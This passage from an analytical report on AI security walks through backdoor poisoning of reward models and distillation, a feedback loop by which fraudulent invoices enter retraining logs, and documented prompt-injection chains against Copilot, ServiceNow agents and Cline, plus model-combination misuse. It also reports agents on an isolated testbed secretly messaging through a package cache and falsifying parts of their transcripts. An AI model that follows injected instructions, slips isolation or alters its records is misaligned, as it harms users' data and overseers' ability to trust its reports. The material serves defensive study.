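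In both of these results, the student received the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, as well as the finished text. A developer who downloads a data set gets only the text. In a third experiment, on predicting the outputs of a small random network, the skill did not pass through text alone. But text alone was enough to improve a student's letter-counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The paper also lists a text-only version of the French backdoor, made with a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

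A company that distils its own models can meet these conditions most easily, because it has the teacher's output probabilities and often uses the same base model for teacher and student. Accidental transmission seems more likely there than an attack. A model with an undetected fault could pass it to its successor through data that passes every filter. An outside attacker would need a manipulated teacher derived from the victim's base model, and would have to get its output into the victim's training set. This is conceivable if the victim builds on a popular open model, but these experiments don't test it.

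In the tests so far, traits did not transfer when the student used a different base model from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the signal depends on a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the training mostly removed the effect, but this may be hard for a developer who doesn't know which traits to compare. The paper's own method is to look for acquired traits in the changes fine-tuning made to the student's parameters, which doesn't require the training data.

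### A model that labels, filters or scores

A model can also influence another by scoring its text during training, without writing any of the training text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied what a dishonest annotator could do with this process. The annotator writes harmful requests that end in a trigger word, then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public data set from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models on it.

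The researchers corrupted a 7-billion-parameter reward model by poisoning only 0.5% of the examples, or 212 comparisons. Without poisoning, the model preferred the safer answer about 73% of the time. With poisoning, this fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present but stayed at about 74% when it was absent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

A malicious annotator had to poison about 5% of the preference data to get the backdoor into the main model, ten times the share needed for the reward model. The attack weakens when the main model is trained because the model writes the answers itself. The annotator can no longer choose or label them, and can influence the model only through the reward model's scores. A backdoor limited to one harmful subject reached the main model with 3% of the data poisoned.

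Rando and Tramèr suggest that the percentage of poisoned examples matters more than the number, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Rando and Tramèr compared showing the model a smaller set of poisoned examples twice with showing it a larger set once, rather than adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones. The training methods also differ, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

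The developer can see and check the labels, but can't find the attack just by searching for harmful requests, because safety training data is supposed to contain them. The attack would be harder if one person wrote the request and another compared the answers. The experiment assumed that nobody did this or made any other quality check, and that the developer used the same requests in both stages.

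A filter can also strengthen an attack. Suppose 1% of the candidate examples are manipulated, and a model that selects training data keeps 10% of the clean ones. If the attacker has found a style the model favours, so that it keeps 30% of the manipulated examples, they will make up about 3% of the training set. If it keeps only 3% of them, their share will fall to about 0.3%. When a language model selects the data, an attacker might also hide an instruction for it in an example. This would be an indirect prompt injection with a delayed effect, but the annotator experiment did not measure how often it would work.

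### Production logs and user feedback

Kiribuchi and colleagues call the path from a running system back into training "continuous learning". In the invoice assistant, this path runs through the logs of finished cases, which a stranger can influence by e-mail.

Suppose that in March, a stranger sends an invoice with a new account number and claims that the change follows the framework agreement. The mail reader wrongly reports the change as confirmed, the company pays, and the log records the case as completed. In April, the company trains a new mail reader on the log, with this case as an example of a correctly read invoice. In May, another invoice arrives with a similar claim. The new reader reports that change as confirmed too, which adds another bad example to the log.

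The company owns the log and can inspect every case in it, but the log records only what the assistant did, not whether it was right. An undetected fraudulent payment looks like any other payment. A misreading can enter the next model in the same way, without any attacker.

This loop is also a form of distillation. The new mail reader is trained on summaries that the old one wrote, and both probably started from the same base model, which subliminal learning requires. Whether hidden traits pass through a few thousand invoice summaries is unknown.

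User feedback gives an outsider a more direct way to influence training. Rando and Tramèr warned that poisoned labels might be harder to control if developers automatically used ratings from millions of untrusted users. Few users may rate answers, which makes each hostile rating count for more. If 1% of a million users each rate one answer, 500 hostile ratings make up 5% of the total. The same share worked in the annotator experiment, but a thumbs-up button gives an attacker less control than an annotator has.

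### When the effect grows or fades

Whether the loop reinforces itself depends on two numbers. Let *h* be the number of cases that the new mail reader gets wrong for each bad case in its training log. Let *s* be the share of those errors that nobody corrects before the next training round. Each bad case then leads to *g* = *hs* bad cases in the next log. If *x* is the number in one log and *a* is the number that the attacker adds during the following quarter, the next log contains

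*x*′ = *a* + *gx*

When the attacker stops, *a* is zero. The number then grows if *g* is above 1 and shrinks if *g* is below 1, much as with the spread between agents.

Suppose the company retrains every quarter from a clean base model, using only the latest log. The first log contains 40 bad cases, and *h* is 3. If clerks catch half of the errors, *g* is 1.5. If they catch 80%, *g* is 0.6. The table shows the number of bad cases in each log.

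| Quarter | Attacker stops, half of errors caught | Attacker stops, 80% caught | Attacker adds 40 each quarter, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 24 | 64 |
| 3 | 90 | 14 | 78 |
| 4 | 135 | 9 | 87 |
| 5 | 203 | 5 | 92 |
| 6 | 304 | 3 | 95 |

The effect fades only if the clerks catch more than two-thirds of the errors. If the attacker persists, the number of cases levels off at *a*/(1 − *g*), or 100, which is two and a half times what the attacker adds each quarter.

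If the company keeps training the old reader instead of starting again from the base model, some of the bad habit may persist without any new examples. If half of it persists, then with 80% of errors caught, *g* rises from 0.6 to 1.1, and an effect that would have faded grows by 10% a quarter.

These figures are invented, and *h* is unlikely to stay constant. Growth must stop once the reader mishandles every invoice it is going to mishandle. The loop also can't produce new bad cases after the attacker stops unless the sentence that misleads the reader appears in honest mail. Ordinary poison rarely got out of Liang and colleagues' teachers for the same reason. An attacker who wants the loop to continue unaided would therefore choose a common phrase, but that would cause more visible errors and give the clerks more chances to notice.

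There may also be a threshold below which bad cases have no effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, it lay between 100 and 250 documents. If the mail reader's threshold were 250, an attacker who got 40 cases into each quarter's log would never reach it as long as the company trained on one quarter at a time and the reader made no further errors. If the company kept all its old logs in the training data, the total would pass the threshold in the seventh quarter, at 280. The real number for an invoice reader could be very different, but keeping old training data can be risky even when each new batch seems too small to matter.

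### How much is known about production training

The poisoning attacks worked on models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't show that a backdoor in a base model survives later training. Liang and colleagues poisoned their own teacher model, and Rando and Tramèr altered a finished data set instead of infiltrating a team of annotators. None of these studies measures how often anyone tries such attacks on a commercial developer.

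Plexal and GCSCC describe five incidents in the AI supply chain, including malware at a chip manufacturer, a malicious package that imitated part of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. All five are leaks or attacks on conventional software, and none involves manipulation passing from one model to another through training.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A backdoor can go unnoticed for years if nobody happens to use the trigger. A developer who discovers strange behaviour then has to work out whether it came from an attack, an accident or a fault in their own data. That requires the training records of every earlier model in the chain, which a company that downloaded its base model seldom has.

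## What have attacks on deployed systems shown?

There are several documented cases of hostile input passing from one component to another in deployed products, which is not true of training. Most are demonstrations by security researchers, many of whom work for companies that sell protection against the weakness they found. In one case, involving the coding tool Cline, a real attack on users followed.

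### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's e-mails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them e-mail. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim used a single e-mail to extract private data.

The e-mail first had to reach the model. Copilot retrieves only text that seems relevant to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long message divided into sections, each presented as a guide to a common office subject such as taking leave, so that Copilot would retrieve one of them for many ordinary questions. The model then had the attacker's instructions and the employee's private data in the same input. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information and include it in the web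 address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

Several safeguards should have prevented this. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the e-mail, which addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside websites, but missed those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from a list of more than two dozen approved addresses, but one of them, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from any other address on request. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the e-mail contained an instruction not to mention that message.

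The researchers found this route by improving on weaker ones. Their first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. Another went through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using the Teams service removed both conditions. "Zero-click" is still a slight overstatement, because the employee has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the e-mail.

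EchoLeak, a demonstration attack, misused Copilot's permission to read whatever the employee could read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim reported the weakness in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the weakness a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

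Ravia's employer sells a product that it says would stop such attacks, and some of his claims of novelty are too strong. He calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use, but Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The main novelty was the number of safeguards that the researchers bypassed in one chain, which Reddy and Gujral also emphasise in their case study, *EchoLeak*. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often an employee's question would have triggered the attack.

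### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use for tasks such as handling support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can look for other agents to help with a task. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, showed how someone with very few permissions could use this feature to read a confidential ticket.

Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. In the description of one ticket, that user put a hostile instruction to copy another ticket's contents into this one, and to find a different agent if the one reading it could not do so. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent read the instruction and recruited a second agent that could edit records, which made the copy. The user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

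This attack misused the administrator's permission because Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of the person who started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they are reading. It is another case of the confused-deputy problem, this time with two agents acting as deputies. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to e-mail the contents of records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

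All of this took place in Costello's own test set-up. He told The Hacker News (2025) the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. ServiceNow also said it intended the behaviour, and it updated its documentation instead of changing the product. By default, agents published to the same chat channel join the same team and can discover one another. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know about the components that make this work, but AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring them.

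Besides the default settings, the attack requires the agents' tools to run without a person approving each action. Costello therefore recommends human approval for powerful tools and separate teams for agents with different jobs. Each customer decides whether to adopt these measures, so ServiceNow's documentation can't show how many organisations remain exposed.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with five million installs, according to its developers. Anyone can open an issue (a public bug report or request) in its GitHub repository. On 21 December 2025, the developers added an agent that used Anthropic's Claude to read each new issue and respond. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

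The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, worked out how a stranger could get from an issue title to the credentials for publishing Cline:

1. The title persuades the agent to install a program that the attacker supplies.
2. The program replaces files in a build cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time.
3. A job that publishes a trial version of Cline every night loads the altered files and runs them.
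4. The attacker's code copies the nightly job's publishing credentials, which also work for the regular version.

Every automated job in a GitHub repository can write to the cache, even if its designer didn't intend it to, so the issue agent could too. Its permissions may still have looked safe because it could not change Cline's source code. GitHub had also made the second step much easier a month before Cline added the agent. It began deleting old files as soon as the cache exceeded its size limit, instead of once a day, so an attacker could get the genuine files deleted within minutes.

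Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran his program in every attempt. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several follow-ups, and published it on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also replaced its publishing credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of software packages. The management page showed no active credentials, so nobody noticed the mistake. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

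On 17 February, somebody used the remaining npm credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It also installed OpenClaw, the agent program in which Cai and colleagues demonstrated inherited weaknesses. Cline published a clean version and revoked the credential about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

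This was a real attack, but it is less certain that it began with the issue agent. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published. He considered the agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test and reused it. Rizwan explains the agent's weakness and how the stolen credential was used, but does not show how the attacker obtained it. The timing makes the agent a likely entry point but does not prove that it was.

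GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. That is reasonable for what happened, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else of substance. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the installation also didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But the attacker could have used the same credential to publish malware, and a risk assessment should start from that possibility rather than from what this attacker chose to do.

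Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It has also replaced its permanent npm credentials with a system that records which source code and automated job produced each release. The company says any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. Rizwan concedes that the old setup in effect let every GitHub user run commands.

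### Instructions relayed between agents

In October 2026, the press reported findings by independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin on agents connected through the Model Context Protocol. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, six organisations acknowledged weaknesses over five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. The article later gives the number of organisations as five.

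The attack starts with an agent that has a minor job, such as translation, and often has weak filters or none. This agent reads a hostile instruction and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent treats requests from other internal agents as trusted, so it carries out the task. The attacker can then make a server send requests to internal network addresses that outsiders can't reach, which is called server-side request forgery.

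Mohiuddin's attacks were demonstrations, and the public accounts give details of only two weaknesses. The one at Rapid7, a security company, scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and the company fixed it in September. The one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. A specially written request could make the toolbox follow a redirect to an internal address without checking where it led. Google's fix limits the addresses the toolbox may contact and rejects an unsafe setting at startup.

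Mohiuddin calls this type of attack "protocol pivoting" because the attacker gets in through one communication standard and then exploits the trust that another places in it. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec disagrees and considers it essentially a form of prompt injection.

Vervier is right about how the attack starts, and the severity scores don't prove Mohiuddin's case. The weakness in Google's toolbox was a familiar fault in a program that makes web requests. It would have needed fixing even if only one model had ever used the toolbox, and its score of 8 doesn't measure how readily one agent obeys another. Mohiuddin's term is more useful for describing the attacker's route after the injection. A company that protects each standard separately might leave the handover between them unchecked,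 which would matter even if the attack isn't a new type.

There is little evidence for the full attack route, which Mohiuddin, publishing as Syed (2026), described in June in the draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. An injected instruction makes an agent use a tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's authority and negotiates with an outside company in its name. The draft reports that Mohiuddin's scanning software detected weak servers in controlled tests, and that checks on production systems were still to come. The October findings may provide some of those checks, but neither of the two known fixes concerns the later steps of delegation and negotiation.

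### The Hugging Face incident

No outsider manipulated the system in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on an unsanctioned message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

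The agents left their messages in the cache of a shared package store, which they were meant to use only for installing software. Like Cline's build cache, it had become a channel that the design did not include. The weakness at Cline let an outsider's code reach a job with valuable credentials, whereas the agents at OpenAI could influence one another without any outside help. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single agent acting as a coordinator.

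That last finding, unlike the number of participants alone, is evidence that some agents influenced others. METR's investigators had access to transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but they relied heavily on AI agents, often unreliable ones, to analyse them. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, though always on a small scale. Reconstructing such an incident therefore requires records that the agents can't alter.

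### What the cases have in common

In each of the four product weaknesses, a safeguard stopped the attacker from doing something directly, but another component could do it for them.

| Product | What the safeguard prevented | How the attack got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Loading images from unapproved addresses | An approved Teams service fetched content from other addresses |
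| ServiceNow Now Assist | Reading other users' tickets | An agent read the ticket with the administrator's rights |
| Cline | Changing the source code through the issue agent | The agent could change cached files that the nightly release job ran |
| Google's MCP Toolbox | Reaching internal addresses from outside | The toolbox was inside the network and followed redirects |

Someone checking only the safeguard could reasonably have concluded that it worked. For example, the ticket system did stop the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket, but it was a mistake to assume that nobody else would open it for that user.

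Much of each chain is also conventional. Khan and Rizwan both note that the individual techniques used against Cline were already known. Language models made them easier to combine, because the attacker could get in through ordinary text the system was meant to read. Only the ServiceNow and Mohiuddin cases depend on one agent instructing another. In EchoLeak, the model's output went to a browser, and in Khan's chain, the altered files went to an ordinary release job. A company that uses only one language model can therefore have the same problem.

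Another case combines features of the ServiceNow and Cline cases. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* summarises a demonstration with agents built on Google's Agent Development Kit. An attacker's proposed code change reached an agent with few permissions, which passed the attacker's text to an agent with more. The second agent could influence code approval and later stages of the release process. PointGuard AI, which sells security products, says Google fixed the reported attack routes before the findings became public.

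### How common are such attacks?

These cases show that the attacks are possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often they happen. Researchers choose which products to examine and usually publish only when they find something. Ten published weaknesses could be all that existed or only 1% of them. Nobody has published how many comparable products researchers attacked without success.

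Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four disclosures about AI agents in about ten days of July 2026. In one, the company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a user's click. The cluster shows that several teams were examining agents, but it is weak evidence that agents had become less secure, since it may just reflect a busy month for researchers.

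Some findings are almost impossible for outsiders to check. Rein Security claims to have found a five-stage exploit chain in a large retailer's shopping assistant. The assistant's chat box had a filter for off-topic requests, but its search field was less protected. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein reported the problem in March 2026 and said in July that the retailer had not fixed it. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so customers can't tell whether they are affected and other researchers can't repeat the test.

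Real attacks are probably harder to count than demonstrations, because competent attackers try to avoid being noticed. The Cline attack became public partly because the attacker published a conspicuous change in an open registry. An EchoLeak attack would have left the employee with an ordinary-looking answer. Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected is some evidence, since Microsoft runs the service and can examine its records, but outsiders cannot verify it.

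Attackers may also prefer methods simpler than manipulating a model. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which reports on research by Cisco, describes a fake npm package that imitated an e-mail integration and secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. The attacker only needed someone to install the package.

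## Does a system made of tested components count as tested?

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant tests the mail reader, the document store, the planner and the payment agent separately, and all four pass. Testing parts is much less work than testing assemblies. If each component comes in three versions, there are 12 parts to test but 81 ways to put them together. Engineers therefore have good reason to want this argument to work:

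1. Each component showed a certain property, such as ignoring hostile instructions, on inputs that its tester chose.
2. Those inputs resemble what the neighbouring components will send.
3. The property is the one that matters for the security of the whole.
4. If every component has the property, so does the system they form.
5. Therefore the system is secure.

A component-level test supports only statement 1. Statements 2 to 4 are assumptions about the assembled system, and any of them can be false even when every test result is correct.

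### Inputs from a tester and inputs from a neighbour

Suppose the mail reader marks a case "checked" when the sender's address is on the supplier list. The planner pays only cases marked "checked", and its designers took the mark to mean that somebody had confirmed the bank account. One tester finds that the reader applies the mark correctly, and another finds that the planner never pays an unmarked case. Both findings are correct, but a thief who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox can still get a payment sent to a false account.

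Even when the designers agree on what a message means, a neighbouring component may send kinds of message that the test hardly covered. If the planner handles 2,000 test reports without a failure, its tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.15% of reports like those. But if only one in 10,000 ordinary reports is of some unusual kind, there is an 82% chance that the test included none of that kind. An attacker who can get the mail reader to write such reports can have them sent to the planner every day.

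The experiments on hijacked agents and forged records fit this pattern. GPT-4o refused to run hostile code when a user asked for it but ran it after another agent passed on a fake error. Orchestrators that detected a forgery when they examined it directly often accepted it from a weaker sub-agent.

### Image scaling

In an image-scaling attack, one component examines a picture and the next component receives a different one. Many image models accept only small pictures of a fixed size, so ordinary software shrinks each picture first. If the original measures 2,240 by 2,240 pixels and the model needs 224 by 224, the simplest method keeps one pixel from each 10-by-10 block. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can change only that 1%. The full-size picture then looks almost normal, but the small one can show whatever the attacker wants.

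Xiao and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In one example, a picture of a sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when software shrinks it. Smoother scaling methods can have the same weakness, because many implementations ignore most of the original pixels when they shrink an image a lot. Quiring and colleagues traced the cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) and found that methods that average all the pixels resist the attack.

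Both components would pass a test. The scaling software makes good small copies of ordinary photographs, and the model correctly labels the picture it receives as a wolf, because the small copy shows a wolf. Training the model to resist adversarial examples wouldn't help, since nothing about the small picture is unusual.

The attack also works on assistants that read text in images. In 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated images containing instructions that became legible only after the images were shrunk. One target was Google's Gemini command-line tool, set up to run other tools without asking the user. The model followed the hidden instructions and sent out data from the user's calendar. Trail of Bits recommended showing users the image the model receives, which fixes the connection without changing either component.

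### Testing the wrong property

A model's test results may be accurate but miss the danger. Peter Garraghan, who runs the AI-testing company Mindgard, gives an example in *Why Testing AI Models in Isolation Misses the Real Security Risk* (SC Magazine UK). His team tested an assistant at a large software provider. The assistant followed its instructions, avoided forbidden topics and didn't readily leak data. But some of its answers looked as if they came from a database, so the testers hid database commands in ordinary-looking requests and obtained company data they should not have been able to see.

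Garraghan argues that a benchmark of the model alone would have missed this, because a model's ability to interpret database commands is dangerous only if the model can reach a database. His reasoning about this case is sound, but one anecdote can't support his claim that the vast majority of AI weaknesses arise this way, and his company sells the kind of testing he recommends.

Choosing the right property to test can be difficult even for a tiny program. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts an example by Wittbold and Johnson. The program gives a random bit *x* to a user with access to secret data, takes a bit *y* from that user, and shows public users *x* XOR *y*, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Public users cannot work out *y* from the result, so the program passes a test of whether outsiders can deduce secret inputs. But the user with secret access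 knows *x* and can choose *y* to make the public result 0 or 1 at will. A spy inside the organisation could use the program to send out any document, one bit at a time.

### Two reports that keep a secret separately

Suppose the company forbids its software to disclose what it pays any single supplier. One program publishes the total paid to all suppliers in March, which is €84,300. Another publishes the March total without the supplier whose contract is up for renewal, which is €80,083. Neither figure reveals what any one supplier received, so both programs follow the rule. But anyone with both figures can subtract one from the other and learn that the excluded supplier received €4,217.

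Researchers met this problem in the 1980s when they designed multilevel computer systems for military use. These systems serve "high" users, who may see secrets, and "low" users, who may not. Different teams built different parts, and the finished systems were usually too complex to analyse as a whole, so designers wanted to verify each part and then connect them. Daryl McCullough showed in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that, for several of the standard definitions of security, connecting parts that each met the definition could produce a system that did not.

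One of them was noninterference, which requires that nothing high users do can affect what low users see. McCullough extended the definition to systems that behave unpredictably. According to *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997), his version requires, roughly, that if you add or remove some high inputs in any possible history of the system, you can get another valid history by changing only high outputs. Low users would see the same thing in both histories, so they can't tell which high inputs occurred.

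A pair of message gateways shows how this can fail. Each gateway handles secret messages and, at a shared signal, publishes whether it has handled an odd or an even number. The count includes an unpredictable number of secret messages that the gateway creates itself. Each gateway satisfies noninterference because its own messages could make the count odd or even, so the published result reveals nothing about how many messages came in.

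Now an engineer connects them so that every message one creates goes to the other. North receives three secret messages from outside and sends four to South, and South sends five to North. North has handled 12 messages and publishes "even". South has handled 9 and publishes "odd". Every message between the two appears in both counts, so the published words differ only when the number of outside messages is odd. A low user who reads both words therefore learns something about the secret traffic.

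The leak depends on the loop. If South sent its five messages somewhere else, they would appear only in South's count, and comparing the two words would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a way to connect components with feedback that preserves it. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) works out which of several related properties survive which kinds of connection. The table covers two components that both have the property.

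| Property | What it requires | Connected one way | Connected in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any high history can occur with any low history | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Deleting all high events from a possible history leaves a possible history | Survives | Survives |
| Generalised noninterference | Low users can't tell which high inputs occurred | Survives | Depends on the system |
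| Generalised noninference | Whatever low users see could have happened without high inputs | Survives | Depends on the system |

McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), he described it as composable, meaning that restrictive components always form a restrictive system.

Security properties that hold however components are connected tend to rule out useful systems. Separability allows no influence in either direction between high and low users, so it forbids a secret archive that records what low users do, even though such an archive leaks nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee proposed a weaker composable property that permits the archive. This problem is harder for the invoice assistant. A rule that outsiders' text must never affect payments would be safe in any arrangement of components, but the assistant exists to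 pay the amounts that outsiders write on their invoices.

These theorems also deal only with what is possible, not with how probable it is. A system could pass even if a low user's observation made one secret 99 times as likely as another, as long as both remained possible. The theorems also require an exact description of each component's behaviour, which nobody has for a language model. McCullough's result still refutes the general principle in statement 4, but it doesn't show that a particular AI system will fail.

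### Differential privacy

Some guarantees do combine by a known rule. Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics with random noise added, so that the results reveal little about any one record. A program *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

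When δ is zero, changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that is about 1.11, so a reader learns very little from one report. If the company added independent noise of this kind to both totals, subtracting one from the other would give the supplier's payment plus the noise from both.

*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) sets out the basic composition theorem, under which *k* programs that are each (ε, δ)-private are together at worst (*k*ε, *k*δ)-private. Apart from the allowance δ, one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Ten reports with ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 1, which raises this factor to 2.7. For a hundred reports, it is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

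Under a finer analysis, ε grows roughly with the square root of *k*, but δ is slightly larger. For the hundred reports, ε falls from 10 to about 6.3 if the company accepts an extra δ of one in a million. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact worst case, including when somebody chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) shows that the bound for separate programs also holds for chains, where each program takes the earlier outputs as input.

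So even here, the whole has a weaker guarantee than its parts. But an engineer can calculate the loss beforehand and stop publishing when it reaches a limit.

The calculation covers only programs that meet the definition. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to systems with several AI components, cites work by Carlini in which a model trained with differential privacy leaked training data once it was part of a larger system. This is consistent with the theorem, because the sum must also include leakage from any other component that handles the private data, such as a filter that compares answers with the training set.

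Resistance to prompt injection has no measure equivalent to ε. An attack success rate is an average over the attacks testers tried, and no theorem combines the rates for four components into an upper limit for the whole system.

### Combining models that are safe alone

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on combining language models, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from early 2024. The experiment paired a frontier model, which was capable but refused harmful requests, with a weaker model that seldom refused but often couldn't do the work. The attacker gave the difficult, harmless part of a job to the frontier model and the easy, harmful part to the weaker one.

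The researchers divided the work themselves for two of the tasks, writing programs with a deliberate security hole and producing realistic nude images of people in described scenes. The programming task covered 300 combinations of program and hole. For the other two, writing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, the weaker model proposed related harmless problems, the frontier model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples.

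The table gives success rates for some of the pairs. Each "Alone" figure is the higher success rate from two methods, either making a single request or dividing the task in the same way but giving every part to one model. The researchers could not test the second method with the image model DALL-E 3.

| Task | Frontier model | Weaker model | Frontier alone | Weaker alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
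| Insecure code | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Insecure code | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 0% | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Insecure code | Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Images, everyday activities | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 14% |
| Images, unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Images, yoga | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1% | 12% | 54% |
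| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.5% | 10.8% | 21.5% |

The often-quoted rise from 3% to 43% is the largest gain for insecure code. Adding Opus improved Mixtral's results so little that the difference could be chance, and Mixtral did slightly worse with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku than on its own. Mistral and Mixtral also succeeded about a quarter of the time without help, so "safe" is too strong a word for them.

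GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the security hole, because experts would have cost too much for 12,000 outputs. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. The tweet experiment is weaker evidence because GPT-4 played the targets, using the posting histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation. The benefit of combining models was 5% for a single target and 33% for a pair.

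The Claude models nearly always refused to write the insecure code, while most of the weaker models tried but lacked the skill. A developer who records both results as "did not produce harmful output" loses the information needed to predict what happens when someone uses the models together.

In this experiment, the attacker combined the models by calling each in turn and carrying the results across by hand or with a script. No product connected the models, and no outsider's text crossed a trust boundary. Jones and colleagues therefore show that models can be safe against misuse individually and still be misused in combination, but their rates don't measure how often a stranger could manipulate the invoice assistant. Their practical conclusion is that a developer's assessment can become outdated without any change to the developer's own model, because every new model can be paired with all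 the existing ones.

### When one flaw supplies what another needs

Research papers on attacks state what the attacker must already have, such as a copy of the model or permission to edit a database. A company may reasonably dismiss an attack if no outsider has that access, but the 2024 survey by Banerjee and colleagues explains why doing so can be a mistake when the company assesses each flaw separately.

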